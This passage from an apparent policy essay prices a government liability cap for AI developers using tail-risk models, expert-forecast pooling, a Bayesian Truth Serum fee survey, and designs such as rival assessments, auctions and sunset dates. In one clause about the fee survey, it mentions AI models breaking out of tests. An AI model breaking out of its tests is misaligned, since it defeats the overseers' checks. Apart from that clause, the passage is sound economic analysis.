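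| Yearly rate of losses above $1 billion | Tail exponent 1.5 | Tail exponent 1 | Tail exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.38 | 3.7 | 17 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 37 | 166 |
| 10% | 38 | 369 | 1,658 |

Estimates of the subsidy's value range from about $0.4 million to about $1.7 billion, a factor of 4,400. The highest estimate corresponds to a loss above $20 billion about once in 80 years, and the lowest to one about once in 89,000 years.

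For a developer with a hypothetical $50 billion in annual revenue, the subsidy ranges from less than 0.001 percent of revenue to 3.3 percent, with 0.07 percent in the middle cell. The company would hardly notice 0.07 percent in its accounts, but 3.3 percent could pay for a great deal of safety work or additional computing.

In this grid, the yearly rate changes the cost by a factor of 100, and the exponent changes it by a factor of 44, as before. As with the insurance policies, the exponent would matter less if the starting figure were for losses closer to the cap. The next table shows what the layer would cost if the forecasters agreed instead that the yearly chance of a loss above $100 billion was 0.1 percent, in millions of dollars, rounded to the nearest ten.

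| Part of the layer | Tail exponent 1.5 | Tail exponent 1 | Tail exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion to $100 billion | 250 | 160 | 130 |
| $100 billion to $800 billion | 130 | 210 | 290 |
| Whole layer | 380 | 370 | 420 |

A lower exponent makes losses above $100 billion larger and losses between $20 billion and $100 billion rarer, and the two effects nearly cancel. So for this cap and this developer, the subsidy is about $400 billion times the yearly chance that the developer would owe more than $100 billion. An institute could help legislators value such a cap by asking its panel for that one probability, with the loss defined only in dollars.

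The closest question so far covered an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, so it gives only an upper limit on the chance of a $100 billion loss. For the median expert, that limit is 3.9 percent a year, which puts the subsidy at no more than about $15 billion a year. The same panel's forecasts also give a lower limit, because a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would certainly do more than $100 billion of damage. In the slow scenario, the median expert put the chance of such a disaster by 2050 at 1 percent, or about 0.04 percent a year, which corresponds to a subsidy of roughly $160 million a year. The subsidy could be lower still, though, because claims might go unpaid after a disaster on that scale.

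The upper limit of $15 billion is nine times the largest number in the grid, but it covers every developer's AI systems, whether or not a court would hold the developer liable. If five similar developers shared the risk equally and victims won a quarter of their cases, each company's cap would be worth at most $750 million a year, or 1.5 percent of the assumed revenue. No survey has asked experts how the risk divides among developers or how often victims would win.

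## Setting a price when the probabilities are disputed

A legislature that grants a liability cap without charging for it has set the price at zero. To set any other price, it needs either an agreed probability or a rule for setting the price without one. Suppose four forecasters put the yearly chance that one developer will owe more than $100 billion at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The cap in the running example is worth about $400 billion times that chance, so its value under the four forecasts is $4 million, $40 million, $400 million and $4 billion a year.

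Some disagreements shrink once everyone answers the same question. Published estimates of the cost of a cyber catastrophe run from about $24 billion to $1.1 trillion, but Trout suspects that they would differ by no more than a factor of ten if they all defined the cost the same way. Some count only insured losses, while others add five years of slower economic growth. Suppose, then, that the four forecasters have all answered the same question about the same loss over the same years and still disagree.

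### One number from four forecasts

The arithmetic mean of the four rates is about 0.28 percent, which makes the cap worth $1.1 billion a year. The geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is about 0.03 percent, which makes it worth $126 million a year.

The arithmetic mean is the most popular way to combine experts' forecasts, according to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017). The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes as an average of the experts' log odds. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), averaging the log odds of 0.1 percent and 50 percent gives about 3 percent, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 25 percent.

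The arithmetic mean of the forecasters' probabilities is correct if one forecaster has the right picture of the world and nobody knows which. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) derive this in *Every pooling rule has its world* and check it by simulation. In their example, a question about "Cambridge" has a 30 percent chance of a yes if the asker means the English city and 80 percent if the asker means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the chance of a yes is 55 percent.

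If one of the four forecasters is right, a government that charged $126 million a year for the cap would overcharge by at most $122 million, but it would undercharge by $3.9 billion if the true chance were 1 in 100. If all four are equally likely to be right, its average shortfall would be about $985 million a year, and it would have to charge $1.1 billion to eliminate that shortfall.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that geometric pooling breaks the rule that the probabilities of separate events add up. The pooled probability of a layer of losses can therefore depend on how an analyst divides it. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance of a loss between $20 billion and $100 billion and a 0.01 percent chance of a larger one, and another forecaster reverses the two numbers. Geometric pooling gives each slice a 0.1 percent chance, for a total of 0.2 percent. But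 both forecasters put the chance of a loss above $20 billion at 1.01 percent, so pooling those estimates directly gives 1.01 percent.

One very low forecast can also pull the geometric mean down without limit. If the forecaster who said 1 in 100,000 had said 1 in a billion, the geometric mean would be a tenth as large, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. A forecast of zero would make the geometric mean zero.

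A very high forecast causes the opposite problem. About 90 percent of the arithmetic mean comes from the forecaster who said 1 in 100. A reader of the essay imagined nine people who put a lottery ticket's chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and one who put it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Another reader simulated forecasters who followed the same news but stopped at different times. The more extreme forecasts tended to come from those who had followed it longer, and averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities.

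*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the geometric method as averaging the experts' evidence. When experts hold separate pieces of evidence, even that average may not be extreme enough, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* reports that the arithmetic mean is on average not extreme enough for yes-or-no events. Suppose the accepted estimate of a risk was 1 in 10,000, and two teams with no data in common each raise it to 1 in 1,000. Each team has found evidence that multiplies the odds by ten, so together they justify a forecast of about 1 in 100. This calculation assumes that both teams are well calibrated, started from the same estimate and have independent evidence.

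Forecasters of AI catastrophe have mostly read the same papers, yet the estimates of the concerned and sceptical groups that worked together still differed by a factor of more than a hundred. They seem to disagree about which picture of AI is right, and that favours taking the arithmetic mean of their forecasts when the aim is an expected cost. A legislature would still need to discard forecasts that rest on a plain mistake and publish how much of the average comes from the highest forecast.

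### Uncertainty about the tail

Disagreement about the tail exponent has a similar effect. Suppose losses above $1 billion happen at a yearly rate of 1 percent, and an analyst gives a 90 percent chance that the exponent is 1.5 and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.7. The layer from $20 billion to $800 billion is then worth $20 million a year, of which $16.6 million comes from the 10 percent chance. Averaging the exponents first would give 1.42 and a value of only $5.3 million. The analyst should average the costs instead, because they rise so steeply as the exponent falls.

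If the layer had no top, even a one-in-a-million chance that the exponent was 0.7 would make the expected cost infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about climate change in 2009. With too few observations, people are unsure how widely outcomes vary, and that uncertainty gives the forecast a fat tail. The expected harm to welfare can then depend almost entirely on outcomes that nobody has seen.

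The argument also relies on a dollar being worth more to people who have less, as in the charge for disasters that make everyone poorer. If *γ*, the strength of people's dislike of risk, is 3, a dollar is worth 1,000 times as much after a 90 percent fall in spending, and a million times as much after a 99 percent fall. Suppose the 90 percent fall has a 1 in 100,000 chance and the 99 percent fall has a 1 in a million chance. A promise to pay a dollar in the first disaster is worth one cent today, while the same promise for the second is worth a dollar. For a 99.9 percent fall with a 1 in 10 million chance, it is worth $100. The total grows without limit as worse and rarer disasters are included. Weitzman accepted that some limit on the value of survival would make the total finite, but the total would then depend on that limit.

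William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under special assumptions, including that the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The result would also justify unlimited spending against asteroid strikes and any other unlikely threat to civilisation. People accept small risks of death for modest sums, so they evidently do not treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad.

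Nordhaus's argument is stronger than Weitzman's for pricing a cap, because the owners can save no more than $780 billion in one accident. Weitzman's argument matters more for victims' uncompensated losses, for an unlimited public layer, and for any extra harm from a developer that takes less care because of the cap.

### Charging for vagueness

Economists call a risk ambiguous when people do not know its odds. In surveys from the late 1980s and 1990s, Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and colleagues asked actuaries and underwriters to price hypothetical policies. The respondents generally set higher premiums when the probability was vague than when it was precise. However, they had no money at stake, and real insurers have competitors. Trout expects ambiguity to raise AI premiums and competition for a new market to lower them.

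Insurers told Trout that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars that included AI catastrophes would cost about 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit a year, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber policies. At 6 to 10 percent, $300 million of AI cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. If the annual chance of a full payout were 2 percent, the price would be three to five times the expected claims, which is normal for catastrophe bonds. If the chance were 0.1 percent, the price would be 60 to 100 times the expected claims. The quotes do not show which probability the insurers had in mind.

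Cyber insurance suggests the extra charge can be large. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, US cyber insurers paid out 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims. Trout treats a figure below 40 percent as a sign of possible overpricing. Vagueness may not be the main cause of the low payout, since the policies also excluded many of the worst scenarios.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this caution into a formal rule in 1989. A decision-maker who cannot settle on one probability keeps a whole set of them, works out the expected result under each, and judges every option by its worst expected result. A softer version puts a weight *θ* on the worst case and 1 − *θ* on the best:

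price = *θ* × highest expected cost + (1 − *θ*) × lowest expected cost.

An insurer would charge $4 billion a year for the cap if it used only the worst of the four forecasts, $2 billion if it set *θ* to one half, and $1.1 billion if it used the arithmetic mean of the forecasts.

The rule's weakness is that the price depends on which forecasters are included. Adding a fifth who said 1 in 10 would raise the worst-case price to $40 billion, even if the other four thought that forecast absurd. The rule suits an insurer that one mistake could bankrupt, but a legislature would first need a defensible way to exclude forecasts, which would mean arguing about the same probabilities.

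### Turning the question round

A break-even analysis calculates how likely accidents would have to be to justify a given price. With a tail exponent of 1, the layer costs $3.69 billion times the yearly rate of losses above $1 billion. For the cap to be worth $1 billion a year, that rate must be 1/3.69, or about 27 percent. The table gives the break-even rates for three exponents.

| Tail exponent | Losses above $1 billion, for a cap worth $100 million a year | Losses above $1 billion, for a cap worth $1 billion a year | Losses above $100 billion, for a cap worth $1 billion a year |
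|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6% | 6% | 0.24% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 27% | 0.27% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 2.7 a year | 0.27% |

The break-even rate for losses above $1 billion varies greatly with the exponent, but the rate for losses above $100 billion hardly changes. Valuing the cap at $1 billion a year implies that this one developer would cause a loss above $100 billion about once every 400 years, and valuing it at $100 million a year implies one about every 4,000 years. Engineers, insurers and the developer's own staff can argue about those frequencies without knowing option theory.

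The method also removes disagreements that do not affect the decision. If the legislature only wants to know whether the cap is worth more than $1 billion a year, the forecasters who said 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 need not settle their differences, because all three estimates put the value below that amount. Only the 1 in 100 estimate puts it above, so the legislature can concentrate on whether that forecaster's reasons are convincing.

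A break-even rate does not show whether the true rate is higher or lower, or what dollar threshold to use in calculating it. A lobbyist could make the cap look harmless by choosing a threshold of $10 billion a year, which the cap's value would reach only if a loss above $100 billion occurred about every 40 years. The legislature could avoid this by tying the threshold to a figure it must set anyway, such as the fee it proposes to charge. The rate compared with the break-even rate must also be the one expected with the cap in place, since a developer with less to lose may take less care.

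### A fee drawn from a survey of experts

Trout (2024) proposes setting the fee for a government indemnity by surveying experts, including the developers who would pay it. Developers would pay for each training run above a size threshold. The fee would depend on effective compute, which is the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and in a regular survey, perhaps yearly, the experts would estimate how likely it was.

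Trout wanted to improve on the old nuclear indemnity fees. Each fee was a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so an operator could not lower it by running the plant more safely. Trout's sample survey question, how likely a disaster is for "an AI trained on compute x", has a similar flaw. Two developers using the same compute would pay the same fee, even if one had much better safeguards, unless the survey covered each developer separately.

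The survey would reward answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. Let *x* be the share of experts who gave a particular answer, *y* the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *p* one expert's own prediction. That expert's score is

ln(*x*/*y*) for the answer they gave, plus the sum over all answers of *x* ln(*p*/*x*).

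The first part rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The sum rewards an accurate prediction, and is at most zero.

Suppose the agency asks 100 experts whether the yearly risk is above 1 in 1,000. Thirty say yes and 70 say no, but on average they had predicted that 15 percent would say yes and 85 percent no. Each yes earns ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69 points, and each no earns ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19 points. An expert who predicted 10 percent yes also loses 0.15 points for that prediction, while one who predicted 30 percent loses nothing.

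The rule works because people treat their own opinion as a clue to other people's. An expert who believes the risk is high expects more colleagues to rate it high than an expert who believes it is low does. So both should expect their own opinion to be more common than the group predicts, and to score best by stating it honestly. This holds only if each expert believes that enough of the others are honest.

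A developer has a reason to lie, because a lower estimate means a lower fee. Suppose it pays $100 million a year in fees and its answer, one of 100, can change that by 1 percent, or $1 million. In the example, answering no instead of yes lowers its score by 0.88 points, so a point would have to be worth more than $1.1 million for the developer to lose money by lying. At that rate, an independent expert who answered no and predicted 10 and 90 would owe almost $400,000. Few academics would take part on those terms, so the agency would have to set higher stakes for developers than for other experts or guarantee the other experts against losses.

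Trout's other solution is to leave a developer's answer out when calculating its own fee. The answer would still affect its rivals' fees, so the developer would have a reason to exaggerate the risk. All the developers could agree to give low answers instead. Trout describes such an agreement as a prisoner's dilemma, since each developer would gain by breaking it and raising its competitors' costs. Trout also proposes heavy fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers and a ban on private surveys of the experts just before the official one.

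Independent experts would have to heavily outnumber the developers, and the pooling method also matters. If 95 experts say 1 in 1,000 and five developers say 1 in a million, the arithmetic mean is 5 percent lower than if everyone had said 1 in 1,000, and the geometric mean is 29 percent lower. The Truth Serum scores the experts, but the agency must still decide how to combine their answers.

The rule has an advantage over a prediction market, which pays out only after the event, because it can score answers without a catastrophe. But if every expert has made the same mistake, their honest answers will be wrong, and there may never be a loss that reveals the mistake. The rule would help most where developers know something that others do not, such as how often their models break out of tests. Trout says that the few studies of the method agree with the theory and that it needs more testing.

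A fee based on the full expected harm would also be much larger than the value of the cap. For the developer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $5 trillion loss, the expected harm is $5 billion a year, and the owners gain $0.78 billion from the cap. The larger fee would correct for limited liability too, which is Trout's aim, but it should not be presented as the price of the cap. Trout would also use some of the revenue to match developers' contributions to safety research. If a developer received research it would otherwise have bought, that benefit should be subtracted from its fee.

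### Designs that need less forecasting

A legislature can also change the option so that less depends on the forecast. The table compares several designs for the running example, assuming five developers with equal risks, each with a 1 percent yearly rate of losses above $1 billion. It gives the average gain to one developer's owners, in millions of dollars a year, after any fees or assessments.

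| Design | Tail exponent 0.7 | Tail exponent 1 | Tail exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of $20 billion, free | 166 | 37 | 3.8 |
| Cap of $20 billion, with a fixed fee of $37 million | 129 | 0 | −33 |
| Cap of $20 billion, with assessments on rivals after a loss | 101 | 17 | 1.0 |
| Cap of $200 billion, free | 84 | 14 | 0.7 |

The fixed fee removes the subsidy only if the government guessed the exponent correctly. If the true exponent is 1.5, the developer pays $33 million a year more than the cap is worth.

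With assessments after a loss, the other four developers each pay up to $30 billion when damages from one developer's accident exceed its cap, so victims of a very large accident collect another $120 billion. Each developer still holds a put on its own accidents but has also written part of its rivals' puts. The expected cost of the assessments changes with the true risk, which nobody has to estimate in advance. If accidents were ten times as frequent, that expected cost would be ten times as high. Across the three exponents, the assessments take back between 39 and 74 percent of the subsidy.

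Trout and colleagues think that sharing leftover liability in this way would encourage AI companies to police one another, since an accident at one would already damage the reputation of all. One objection is that careful developers would pay for careless ones. The companies may also be unable to pay when the money is needed. A catastrophe would cut the value of every AI company, and if one flaw affected all five models, the firms that owed assessments would also face claims of their own. A $30 billion bill could bankrupt a startup that had done nothing wrong, and a company could avoid future assessments by leaving the market.

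The government could auction 1 percent of the layer between $20 billion and $800 billion to private investors and use the winning price to set the fee for the rest. The investors would then write a small part of the option. The developer's gain would change only if it had to pay the fee.

If the four forecasters were the bidders and each asked only for the expected cost, they would ask for $40,000, $400,000, $4 million and $40 million a year. The lowest bid would win, so the price would reflect the most optimistic bidder's belief. If each could cover only a quarter of the slice, the government would need all four, and the highest bid it accepted would come from the most pessimistic bidder. The price would therefore depend on how much the government tried to sell.

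Investors would also have to put up $7.8 billion in collateral. If they wanted a load of 4 percent a year on it, their bids would run from about $312 million to $352 million, and the load would obscure nearly all of the difference in their beliefs. Auctioning a lower layer, where losses are more likely, would reveal more about those beliefs. Trout and colleagues point out, when discussing catastrophe bonds, that somebody still has to assess such a risk before it can be sold, which is expensive. A bidder would need access to the developer's safety records, which the developer may not want to give.

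Raising the cap to $200 billion raises the strike of the developer's option and cuts the subsidy by 49 percent if the exponent is 0.7 and by 81 percent if it is 1.5. If the public layer also started at $200 billion, the Treasury would pay less often. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates falls from $162 million a year to $83 million, so a mistake would cost less. But the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest rises from 44 to 119, because the remaining losses are further out in the tail.

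A developer might be unable to insure the extra $180 billion. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects the private market to fail for mandatory catastrophe cover much above $500 million. Large companies could rely on their own assets instead, but a company worth $50 billion would gain nothing from a $200 billion cap, so the government could not demand safety measures in return for it.

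A sunset date shortens the term of the option. With an exponent of 1 and no growth in accident frequency, ten years of the cap are worth $299 million today and four years are worth $134 million, so a four-year sunset would remove 55 percent of the value. If accidents became 30 percent more frequent each year, the figures would be $1.18 billion and $205 million, a reduction of 83 percent. The sunset removes most of the value that depends on how widely people will use AI in the 2030s.

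Investors might not believe the cap will expire on schedule. Congress has repeatedly renewed both the Price-Anderson Act and the terrorism insurance programme, and a developer that expects renewal will value a four-year cap as a longer one. The law must also address models released before the cap expires that cause harm afterwards. If protection depends on the release date, a developer could rush to release a model in the final month.

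Four years without a disaster would not settle the dispute over the probabilities either. If the four forecasters started with equal credibility, those four years would lower the arithmetic mean only from 0.278 to 0.271 percent, and a century without a disaster would only halve it. The review would be useful if the law had meanwhile required incident reports, independent tests and insurance prices, so that Congress had more to judge by than the absence of a disaster.

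Trout suggests that a programme could shift more of the risk to private companies as they become able to manage it, instead of expiring. A cap that started at $20 billion and rose by $20 billion each year would reach $100 billion in its fifth year without another vote in Congress. With an exponent of 1, the developer's option would then be worth $21 million a year instead of $37 million.
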